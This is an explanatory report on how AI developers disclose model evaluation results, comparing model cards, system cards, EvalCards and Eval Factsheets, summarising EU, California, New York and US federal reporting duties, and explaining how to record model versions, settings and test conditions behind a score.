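# Standardised disclosure of AI model evaluation results beyond model cards

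## What an evaluation disclosure adds to a model card or system card

An evaluation disclosure is a structured account of what the tests run on an AI model covered, the conditions they were run under, who ran them and what the results were. It is meant to let readers who were not there interpret the scores and, where possible, check them. AI developers already publish test results in model cards and system cards. A *model card* is a short document about one model's uses, training, test results and limits. A *system card* is a developer's release document about a whole AI system, including its safeguards and safety testing. Developers use the two names loosely, and *model report* is the umbrella term for any document a developer publishes at release that includes a model's evaluations. The case for adding an evaluation disclosure is that a test score means little without the context of the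 test.

### What a bare score leaves out

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scores 84% on a medical benchmark. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so the announcement sounds like an exam result. But from that sentence alone a reader cannot tell:

- which version of the model the developer means
- what language the questions were in
- what prompt went with each question
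- how the tester turned the answers into a percentage
- how many questions there were
- who the tester was

Versions matter because developers revise a model without renaming it, so two accurate scores published under the same name can differ. OpenAI publishes scores for older models beside those of each new one, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that these comparison scores may come from later versions of the older models and so may differ from the scores at launch. The test language also matters, because a clinic in Lisbon can learn little about how a model handles Portuguese from medical questions asked only in English.

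The *prompt* is the text that a tester gives the model for each question. It may contain only the question (zero-shot), or it may add worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) gathers the published scores of OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. The model scored 85.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the prompt included eight worked examples with the reasoning written out, and 23.2 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, when it included fifteen examples.

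The same collection shows why a reader needs to know the *metric*, the rule that turns a model's answers into a number. The 85.1 is an exact-match score, the percentage of answers that match the reference answer. The model's 29.1 on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, is a win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred its reply to a rival model's. The two figures are not comparable, but without their metrics a reader could take the first for a good result and the second for a bad one.

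The fewer questions a benchmark has, the more its score could be due to chance. If the medical benchmark has 50 questions, a score of 84% means 42 right answers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 92%. With 5,000 questions, the interval runs from about 83% to 85%.

A *harness* is the software that presents test items to a model and scores its answers. One harness may treat "B", "(b)" and "the answer is B" as the same reply, while a stricter one marks two of them wrong. *Elicitation* is everything a tester does to get a model's best performance, such as writing prompts, providing tools, allowing repeated attempts or giving the model extra training. It can change the score a lot. A model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly scores about 60% on a single try. If the tester allows two independent tries and passes the item when either is correct, the expected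 score is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, which could account for the announced 84%.

An evaluation disclosure also identifies the tester. In a *first-party evaluation* the developer tests its own model, and in a *third-party evaluation* an outside body does. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, reports a first-party score of 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a third-party evaluation. An outside tester removes only one reason to doubt a result, and readers also need to know the test conditions. AISI tested three OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, which is how the public gets them.

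*Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (AI Research Center, 2026) discusses a similar bare score, 82% accuracy, and asks for still more detail: the settings that control how the model picks its words, any items the tester left out, a comparison score, and the date of the test. It also cites HELM Capabilities, a 2025 Stanford project by Xu, Mai and Liang, who found that developers, benchmark makers and outside leaderboards can publish substantially different and sometimes conflicting scores. Without the conditions behind each score, nobody can tell which scores, if any, are wrong.

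### What model cards and system cards record

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues proposed that every trained machine-learning model come with a model card. This structured sheet would list the model's version and type, its intended and excluded uses, the data and metrics used to evaluate it, the results, ethical considerations and known limits. Evaluation conditions were therefore part of the original proposal.

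A model card describes a model that other people will reuse. One language model can end up inside a document search, a customer-service assistant and a writing tool. Each adds its own parts, such as standing instructions, a search over private files, permission to use other software, filters or human review. The AI Research Center observes that those parts can alter both performance and risk while the underlying model stays the same. A hospital that reads the model card does not learn about the application that its supplier has built around the model.

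*AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), distinguishes system cards from model cards. According to the Center's summary, NTIA treats system cards as disclosures about entire AI systems, which often consist of several models or other components working together. A system card can explain how the whole system processes an input and behaves in real use, which a card for a single model may not cover. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used a router to send each question to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, with smaller models as fallbacks, so a score for the reasoning model alone did not show what a given user would get.

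In practice, documents follow the definition only roughly. Anthropic, another AI developer, uses "system card" for documents about a model's capabilities, its safety evaluations and the decision to release it. NTIA found that model cards, system cards and the technical reports around them vary widely in breadth and depth. Readers struggle to compare them and often cannot tell whether a missing fact is unknown or just unpublished.

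OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, illustrates what a system card now contains. It begins with a change log, a safety overview, a section on data and training, and an account of how OpenAI used the two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, internally. It then assesses the models under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for matching safeguards to dangerous capabilities, which has thresholds named High and Critical. The assessment covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, OpenAI separates the evaluations that bore on a threshold decision from "additional informational assessments". The card then covers safeguards and threat modelling (a *threat model* describes who might cause harm with a model, by what route and with what help from it). A commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through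 the later sections, which cover resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse), security controls, model behaviour, alignment, and how well overseers can monitor the model's written reasoning.

OpenAI arranged the evidence under these headings around what it had to decide before release, which was how dangerous the models were and what protection they needed. That order makes sense for a release document, but it does not help someone who wants to look up a score or compare one card with the next. In the GPT-6 Astra card, from eleven weeks earlier, OpenAI covered jailbreaks in chapter 5 and the Preparedness assessment separately in chapter 10. In the November card, the Preparedness assessment is chapter 2 and includes the jailbreak results.

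### The object that each document describes

Other formats come up in the same discussions. FactSheets (Arnold and colleagues, 2019) are declarations by the supplier of an AI service. In Datasheets for Datasets (Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the makers of a dataset explain how they built it and what they meant it for. BenchmarkCards (Sokol and colleagues, 2024) describe what a language-model benchmark measures and how to read its results. Dhar and colleagues compare these formats with the model card by the object each one describes. The table applies that comparison to the hospital and its 84%, and adds system cards and evaluation disclosures.

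| Document | Object | What the hospital can learn | What stays open about the 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | A model | Intended uses, training, known limits | Often, which prompt and metric lie behind the score |
| System card | An assembled system | Which models and safeguards work together | Whether the score belongs to the bare model or the whole system, unless the developer states it |
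| FactSheet | A service | How the supplier monitors the service and keeps usage data | How the underlying model performs apart from the service |
| Datasheet | A dataset | Where the medical questions came from | How any model did on them |
| BenchmarkCard | A benchmark | What the questions measure, and their weak points | How this model did on them |
| Evaluation disclosure | An evaluation and its results | Version, language, prompt, metric, item count and tester | How the hospital's own application will behave |

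The last cell matters as much as the others. Even a perfect account of a test doesn't show that the test measures the right thing, and the AI Research Center rightly insists that being able to repeat a procedure doesn't prove this either. A BenchmarkCard can help here, and Dhar and colleagues suggest linking each benchmark's name to its card where one exists.

Keeping the objects separate also protects readers from evidence that no longer applies. In each of the following cases, which are the AI Research Center's but adapted to a hospital, someone supports a claim about one object with evidence about another. If the hospital's supplier replaces the model but leaves the screen unchanged, the description of the system still looks right, but the old scores no longer apply to it. If the supplier keeps the model but lets it search the web, the model card remains accurate while the system's risks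 change. If a tester rewrites the prompt template between releases, an apparent improvement may be due to the template.

### The argument for a separate document

Dhar and colleagues reviewed 68 papers, published between 2018 and 2025, on how people report AI evaluations. They sorted the complaints into three groups. The first is about missing details of method, without which nobody can repeat a test. The second is about results that readers cannot find or understand. The third is about accountability, where outsiders have too little evidence to assess a risk and no clear way to dispute a claim.

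They then checked the older formats against that list and criticised the model card on two points. The template does not prescribe how a developer should link each capability to its benchmark, prompt and metric. It also has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments, though it does have a heading for ethical considerations.

Both gaps exist because Mitchell and colleagues wrote the template in 2019 for traditional machine learning, before today's general-purpose models. If a model does one job, such as sorting photographs, there is one main test, and a reader is unlikely to attach the result to the wrong claim. The developer of a general-purpose model claims dozens of abilities. It can fill in every heading of the template and still leave readers to work out which score supports which claim, for example by praising the model's reasoning in one paragraph and listing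 fifteen scores in another.

Dhar and colleagues tried to work this out for three models. For OLMo 2, whose makers publish more than most, they often had to search the cited papers and the benchmarks' websites to learn which metric a number reported. Its safety result was a single average, 80.6, over six datasets. That average could come from six scores of 80.6, or from five of 95 and one of 8.6, so a reader concerned about one risk, such as false statements, cannot tell how the model scored on it. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they listed thirteen benchmark scores from the launch material and could not establish the metric for any of them.

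These three models are only an illustration, though larger audits of published cards also find gaps. They do show that a fixed form makes omissions easier to see. When Dhar and colleagues put the Gemini scores into their own template, called EvalCards, every entry in the metric column was "N.A." The same omission was easy to miss in the launch post, which presented the scores in prose.

### The argument for better sections in existing documents

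A developer could instead put such a table in the model card. Dhar and colleagues concede that model cards are "adaptable", and nothing in the 2019 proposal rules out adding a column for prompts or a chapter on safety.

Their case is also incomplete, because they examine model cards, FactSheets, Datasheets and BenchmarkCards but not system cards. The complaint that safety results have no proper place is fair for the seven-year-old model card template, but hard to sustain for the system cards that the largest developers now publish. Biology alone takes up pages 7 to 22 of the GPT-6.2 system card. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of one test there, Bio-Probe, which measures whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI states that the items are 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics,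 who ran the experiments in 2025 or 2026. An evaluation disclosure would add little about the number of items or their source.

The AI Research Center acknowledges that a further document also means duplicate text, more upkeep and one more place for a confused reader to look, though it still argues in favour of one. People who leave the evaluation section of a model card blank may well leave a new document blank too. In 2024, Liang and colleagues went through 32,111 model cards and found that section among those completed least often.

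A long system card can still be easy to misread if it reports results separately from the conditions of testing. The card for GPT-6 Astra runs to more than 70 pages, and the conditions change from one part to the next. OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks, which use difficult conversations based on real use, and its jailbreak tests on the model without system-level safeguards. For the tests concerning users under 18, it left the protections for that age group in place. It also tested conversations about self-harm and violence with an extra safeguard that combines warning signs across several conversations. OpenAI states each of these conditions in the paragraphs around the tables, so a figure copied from a table loses the information needed to interpret it.

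Few people read such a card from end to end. Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards in detail for readers who want detail, says that many items belong in the card in case something goes wrong, and that he tried to skip the ones that look as expected. That is reasonable for a commentator, but a hospital's purchasing team may need one of the items he skipped.

On 22 September, nineteen days after publishing the same card, OpenAI replaced the main text's values for GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because a misconfiguration had affected the earlier runs. The change log has one sentence about the correction. In a long narrative document, the new number replaces the old one. If a developer keeps a record for each result that includes the run's settings, it can attach the correction to the affected figures, and readers can see what changed between the runs.

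Much of the disagreement comes from treating a separate document as a separate publication. The AI Research Center accepts that people can read a single comprehensive report, provided that the underlying records of the model, the system's structure and how each test ran stay separable and are linked by exact version numbers. That standard seems right. There is good evidence for keeping a separate record of each evaluation, since the trouble that Dhar and colleagues had with OLMo 2 and the shifting conditions in OpenAI's card are both failures to keep a score and its conditions together. The evidence for a separate publication is thin, and Dhar and colleagues say that the usefulness of their own format still needs testing with real readers.

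A developer that already writes a system card has little extra work to do. The people who ran the tests had to choose a version, a prompt and a metric, so the facts are already somewhere in the company. The invented medical score and its conditions fit on one line of an annex: release of 3 March; English; 1,200 four-option questions; no worked examples; one attempt per question; scored by exact match; tested by the developer; 84%, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 86%.

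## What the law requires and which reporting format to use

Whether a developer has to disclose a result like the medical 84%, and to whom, depends mainly on where it offers the model and how much computation it used in training. In December 2026 the main laws are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the EU rules, developers give detailed evidence to a regulator in private. The two states require developers to publish a report, but it can be short, and only the largest developers must summarise their evaluations. No law prescribes a layout for evaluation results, so developers still have to choose a format.

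### The EU AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to anyone who puts a *general-purpose AI model* on the EU market. Such a model can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into their products. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission set a rough threshold for which models count as general-purpose. The model must generate language, images or video, and its training must have used more than 10²³ operations.

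The provider of such a model must write technical documentation that covers the model's testing and "the results of its evaluation", and keep it up to date. The provider has to share this documentation only if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or a national authority requests it. Companies that build on the model get separate information about what it can and cannot do. The public gets a summary of the training data but no test results.

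Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which for an ordinary model include its intended tasks, release date, architecture, input and output types, licence, training methods, data, computation and energy use. The list has no item for evaluation results, although Article 53 mentions them. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), a study of language models for the German public sector, points to a similar gap in the EU's voluntary Model Documentation Form. The study drew 21 questions from the form and its accompanying chapter and sorted them into seven domains, none of which covers evaluation results. The provider of an ordinary model must therefore document its results with little official guidance on how to present them.

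If a provider releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, it does not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and the public summary of training data.

The exemption does not cover models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) states that providers of these models must meet the duties in Article 55 as well as those in Article 53. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Annex XI also requires a detailed description of their evaluation strategies, including the results,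 criteria, metrics and method for finding the model's limits.

Neither article obliges a provider to use an outside evaluator, and Annex XI requires details of external adversarial testing only if any took place. The articles also contain no redaction clause for the technical documentation. Its readers are officials, and Article 78 requires them to protect trade secrets. The providers' duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them with fines.

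### The EU Code of Practice

Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the Code gives guidance on model documentation and copyright and, for the most advanced models, on risk management. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they meet Articles 53 and 55, while other providers must show this another way.

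A signatory whose model has systemic risk sends the AI Office a *Model Report* by the time the model reaches the market. The AI Office can accept a full report up to 15 business days late from a signatory acting in good faith, but wants an interim one at once. For the full report, the signatory has to supply:

- its reasons for judging the risk acceptable
- the results of its risk evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one
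- the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators had
- the outside evaluators' own reports, if these exist and confidentiality allows
- a justification, if no outside evaluator took part

Outside evaluation is thus the default. A signatory can go without it if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that Appendix 3 of the Code also requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test is sound on its own terms), external validity (the result carries over to real use) and reproducibility (someone else can repeat the test).

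The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless a national security law requires them. The signatory publishes a summary with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The signatory may remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code does not require it to mark what it removed or name its evaluators in the summary. A hospital reading the summary may therefore be unable to tell whether a test is missing because nobody ran it or because the developer removed it.

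### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers *frontier developers*, those who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's for systemic risk, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls under Article 55 in the EU but is not covered by SB 53.

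A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must contain seven items, none of which is an evaluation result: the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

A frontier developer is *large* if its annual revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its published safety framework. The Act limits "catastrophic risk" to disasters, such as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to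 over a billion dollars of damage. A developer could omit the medical 84% and still comply. It could also meet the requirement on third-party evaluators without naming them, for instance by writing that two outside organisations tested the model's knowledge of biology.

SB 53 is stricter than the EU Code about public redactions. A developer may redact information to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must tell readers the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

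Large developers must also privately send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a careless statement about a safety test can cost them more than leaving out a mathematics result.

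### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes two tiers of duties, with the heavier ones on large frontier developers. The tiers and the threshold of 10²⁶ operations both come from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Both laws divide the tiers at $500 million in annual revenue (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*).

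Here too, the developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys the model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host, license or build on other people's models have no such duty. The hospital and its software supplier are therefore outside the Act. They can read the developer's report but need not write their own.

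The amended RAISE Act is modelled on California's SB 53, so a developer can draft one report for both states, including the summaries of risk assessments and outside involvement and the explanations for each redaction that California requires. The developer should still check that draft against New York's wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes closer alignment, not identical duties. The two laws may also diverge, since Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act.

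### Federal measures

The US federal government relies on voluntary cooperation from developers. Its main contact with them is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and that NIST now calls the body the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Most of its evaluation documents still use the old name.

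CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses models from other countries, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Developers that sell to the government may also face CAISI's tests during procurement, because NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluation at that stage.

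The administration also has a voluntary framework for testing AI, but the public knows little about it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents on the framework, despite an agreement in September with a non-profit that had sued for them. Without those documents, outsiders can hardly tell what participating developers hand over or may withhold. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveyed state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans in September and found proposals for mandatory outside testing among them.

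### EvalCards

A developer that knows its legal duties still needs a format for reporting its results. EvalCards, the template that Dhar and colleagues filled in for three models, is one candidate for reporting on a whole model. They developed it from a review of 68 papers. To find the papers, they started with seven well-known works on evaluation reporting, followed citations backwards and forwards, and searched three databases for phrases such as "evaluation report" and "evaluation disclosure". They kept papers that identified a reporting problem, examined its consequences or proposed a new practice, and dropped those that only introduced a benchmark or method.

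For each paper, one author noted the shortcomings it described and what these meant for people who rely on evaluations, and two others checked the notes. They grouped the notes into what became the framework's three dimensions: reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. The first version of the paper, from 2025, called the third dimension governance, which is now one part of accountability. The review is a good guide to what specialists complain about, but it cannot show how common each fault is in published reports. It also draws on papers rather than interviews with people who have to choose a model.

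The reproducibility dimension supplies most of the card's fields. The table shows them with the invented medical result from the previous section filled in.

| Part of the card | Fields | Entry for the medical result |
|---|---|---|
| Modalities | Types of input and output tested | Text in, text out |
| Languages | Number and list of languages tested | 1: English |
| Capability evaluations | Ability, benchmark, metric, zero-shot score, score with other prompting | Medical knowledge; name of the benchmark; exact match; 84; N.A. |
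| Safety evaluations | Safety feature, benchmark, metric, the same two score columns | N.A. |
| Third-party risk assessment | Evaluator, risk, result, link to the report | N.A. |
| Developer footnotes | Free text, links to code and further assessments | Release of 3 March; 1,200 questions; one attempt each; 95% confidence interval of 82% to 86% |

The main columns list each score with its metric and prompting, but four facts that a careful reader needs are in the footnotes, where a hurried developer may omit them. Dhar and colleagues call the layout preliminary and suggest that later versions could standardise benchmark versions and language codes and record computing cost. Columns for the number of items and the uncertainty would be more useful for comparing scores.

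Two of the conventions also need care. Dhar and colleagues, as outsiders, write "N.A." where they found no public information. A developer filling in its own card knows whether it ran a test, so it should write "not tested" or "tested, not published" instead. When Dhar and colleagues could not tell how a model had been prompted, they put its score in the column for other prompting. An entry there can mean either that the prompt included worked examples or that nobody outside the company knows how the model was prompted. A developer should give the exact prompt or link to it.

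Accessibility, one of the other two dimensions, means that a report should be easy to write, read and find. Dhar and colleagues do not want the format to force developers into expensive tests, so a card with an empty safety section is still valid. They recommend giving report writers completed examples. A developer would put the card where people get the model, such as in a file called evalcard.md on the code-sharing site GitHub or in the documentation for paying customers.

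Accountability has three parts. For risk, the card names outside assessors and links to their work on the same version of the model. For governance, it has space for evidence that regulators require, such as the evaluations and adversarial testing under Article 55. For response, the developer publishes a form for disputing a claim, names the team that will answer, and sets criteria and deadlines for handling disputes. If a challenger is right, the developer corrects the result or tests again.

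The similar name of *Evaluation Cards* (2026) belongs to a separate project, which drew on 52 papers and on interviews with 12 practitioners.

### Eval Factsheets

An EvalCard gives each benchmark one row, which has no room to explain how the benchmark works. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, propose a form for that purpose. It describes an evaluation method, whichever models go through it, in 27 questions, some mandatory and some optional. The questions cover five dimensions:

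- Context: who made the evaluation, when and for what purpose
- Scope: which capabilities and properties it measures, and with what types of input and output
- Structure: where the items and reference answers came from, how many there are, and whether they change over time
- Method: who or what judges the answers, by what procedure, and how much access to the model this takes
- Alignment: what reason there is to trust the results, including checks on validity, comparison scores, robustness and known limitations

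"Alignment" here means how well a test measures what it is said to measure. The question about purpose is useful because a test can suit one purpose and not another. Bordes and colleagues distinguish tests that guide a model's development, help a buyer choose between models, check readiness for use, or advance research. A development team wants fast results and detailed information about errors, while a hospital choosing between two models wants a fair comparison on tasks like its own.

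The form also saves work, because three developers that report scores on the same medical benchmark can link to one factsheet instead of each explaining where the questions came from. The factsheet doesn't cover how each developer ran the test, so a developer that rewrote the prompt or allowed two attempts per question has to report that beside its own score.

The examples that Bordes and colleagues filled in show that a complete form can still mislead, so someone who knows the evaluation has to check the entries. Their sheet for ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, gives the size as "large" and the total as 14 million images, but on their own scale anything above a million is "very large". The test set that produces the score has only 100,000 images. Their sheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, lists 80 questions but describes the design as a continuous arena with periodic updates,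 which fits Chatbot Arena, a different project that the same sheet lists as a similar benchmark.

### Guidance from CAISI and NIST

CAISI's reporting guidance is part of NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and CAISI wrote them mainly for technical staff at organizations that test AI systems, including developers and outside evaluators.

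The International Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, built on this draft in July 2026 with guidance for third-party evaluators. Under the guidance, evaluators should write down before testing what they want to find out and what each benchmark measures. If they then adjust the prompts or scoring, they should document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This record matters because trying twenty prompts and reporting the best result is a different test from using only the first prompt.

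UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which summarises the Network members' discussions in San Diego in 2025, calls report templates an effective way to make results transparent and repeatable. It also asks evaluators to describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation, and to put the main findings in language that non-specialists can follow. The participants did not agree on how flexible a template should be, because evaluations vary so much. A sensible compromise is to standardise the fields that apply to every test, such as the model version, metric and tester, and leave the rest open, since a field for the number of multiple-choice questions is of little use for reporting a day-long test in a simulated company network.

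A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, August 2026), describes a method for designing an assessment but does not prescribe a form for publishing the results. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organization goes through four stages to turn its goals into a custom assessment, the "TEVV-Athlon". In it, AI systems face a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to whatever the organization wants to measure.

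A hospital might use the method to decide that, in addition to the medical benchmark, it needs a trial with its own staff and an assessment of how often they catch the model's mistakes. It would then need another format to report the results. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026, so the details may change.

NIST has also been drafting a documentation standard that is closer to a reporting format. It would guide the writing of public documents about models and datasets, and list the fields that these documents should or could include. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) describes the expected result as more of an overall guide than a detailed account of every field. NIST intends to pass the draft to standards organizations, which will probably change it further. Developers releasing a model soon can borrow from the draft, but they cannot claim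 to meet a finished standard.

### Choosing a format

The choice is easier in this order:

1. List what the applicable laws require and write those parts first, since no format covers them all.
2. Decide whether the reader needs to know about a model, a test or an outside assessment, and pick the format made for it.
3. Give every score its own record of the conditions, whatever the format. Every Eval Ever, a shared data format for results, can hold these records in a form that software can read.

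| Situation | Where to start | What this choice leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight release | An EvalCard, linked from the model card | Item counts, uncertainty and number of attempts, unless the developer adds them in the footnotes |
| Frontier release | A system card with the legally required contents, an EvalCard as its summary table, and an annex of individual results | Whatever the developer redacts, and the fuller evidence that only the AI Office sees |
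| Single benchmark run | An Eval Factsheet for the benchmark, with the score and its conditions beside it | The model's other abilities, and its safety |
| Outside assessment | A separate account of each evaluation, following the CAISI draft and the Network's guidance | The terms on which the evaluator worked, and good coverage of tests that are not automated |

For a small open-weight release, the burden on the developer matters most. A team of five giving away its model may have no legal duty to report evaluations, because the model is far below the American thresholds and the EU exempts it from the technical documentation if the licence and the published information qualify. An EvalCard takes little time if the team has already run the tests, and it shows at a glance which tests the team did not run.

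A frontier developer, by contrast, has too much material for one table. A single row for "biology" would leave out the reasoning that led from several tests to a release decision. The system card should keep that reasoning. STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, covers what to record about the tests that support it. The EvalCard can then serve as a table of contents for readers who only want to find a score.

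The Network's guidance covers automated tests that already exist, but not how to interpret the results. It also leaves out attempts to break safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and expert judgement, and it refers readers elsewhere for most tests of AI agents. These are often the reason for bringing in an outside assessor. An assessor who does such work needs a longer report, and can use the Audit Cards format to describe who did the testing, what access they had and on what terms.

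Completing one of these formats does not by itself satisfy any of the laws. An EvalCard has fields for only two of the seven items that California requires from every frontier developer, and one of those is a poor match because California requires the languages the model supports, whereas the card lists the languages tested. The card has no dedicated field for the intended uses or for an account of catastrophic-risk assessments. In the EU, an EvalCard would supply the metrics that Annex XI requires for a model with systemic risk, but not the method for identifying the model's limitations, and the Code's Model Report also requires random samples of inputs and outputs. An Eval Factsheet describes a test and contains no results for the developer's model. The CAISI and NIST drafts are voluntary, and following them does not fulfil a duty imposed by law.

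Developers can still use one document for both purposes. SB 53 allows a transparency report to be part of a larger document, and it mentions model cards and system cards by name. A frontier developer can put the seven items and the risk summaries at the front of its system card, followed by the EvalCard. It needs a second, fuller version for the AI Office, because a signatory to the Code may not send the regulator the redacted text it gives the public.

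## Recording the model version, modalities and languages tested

In any of these formats, the record of a score begins with the model the tester used, its settings, and the form and language of the questions. Outsiders who try to work out these details later often fail.

### The exact model

A product name can cover several models. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), the model card for a release that April, reports scores from a model whose identifier begins "gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03", where "exp" marks an experimental version. The experimental and preview versions may have been the same model, but readers cannot tell from the names alone. If the tested and released models have different identifiers, the developer should give both and state whether anything changed between them.

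Where possible, the tester should use a *snapshot*, a dated copy of the model that the developer no longer changes. One snapshot can still give different results under different settings, so the record needs more than the identifier. For the invented medical test it might read:

| Entry | Medical test |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Snapshot of 3 March |
| Variant | Instruction-tuned, at the precision of the public release |
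| Reasoning setting | Medium effort |
| Tools | None (no web search, no code execution) |
| Safeguards | Refusals learned in training; no filters on inputs or outputs |
| Access and date | Public programming interface, 5 March |

The variant matters most for open-weight models. A *base model* has learned to continue text, while an *instruction-tuned* model has had further training to answer requests. Google publishes both variants of its open Gemma 4 models, as Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* explains, so a score for "Gemma 4" could belong to either. Other companies distribute altered copies. NVIDIA's *Model Overview* describes a *quantised* copy of the 26B size, which stores the model's weights at lower precision to use less memory. A copy like this should have its own scores, or a note that the scores belong to Google's original.

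Specialised versions of a model raise the same problem. Google planned to publish its fuller safety report only once per model family. Fortune reported an AI governance expert's warning that versions tuned for coding or cybersecurity might then have no published results of their own, although they can behave very differently from the original model.

Many developers also let customers choose how long a model reasons before it answers. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2025) describes a switch for the model's "thinking" and a budget that limits it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from September 2026, has effort levels. If a developer reports a score at the highest effort level and a hospital uses the lowest, the hospital can't rely on that score, even though the model is the same.

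Tools can also change a model's score. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that Google's model scored 95.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, without tools and 100% when it could run code. It correctly lists the two results on separate rows.

The record needs an entry for safeguards, as AISI's tests of OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off show. In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends testing the model and the deployed product separately. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A harmful answer may come from weak safety training or a filter that failed to catch it, and a combined result can't show which needs fixing.

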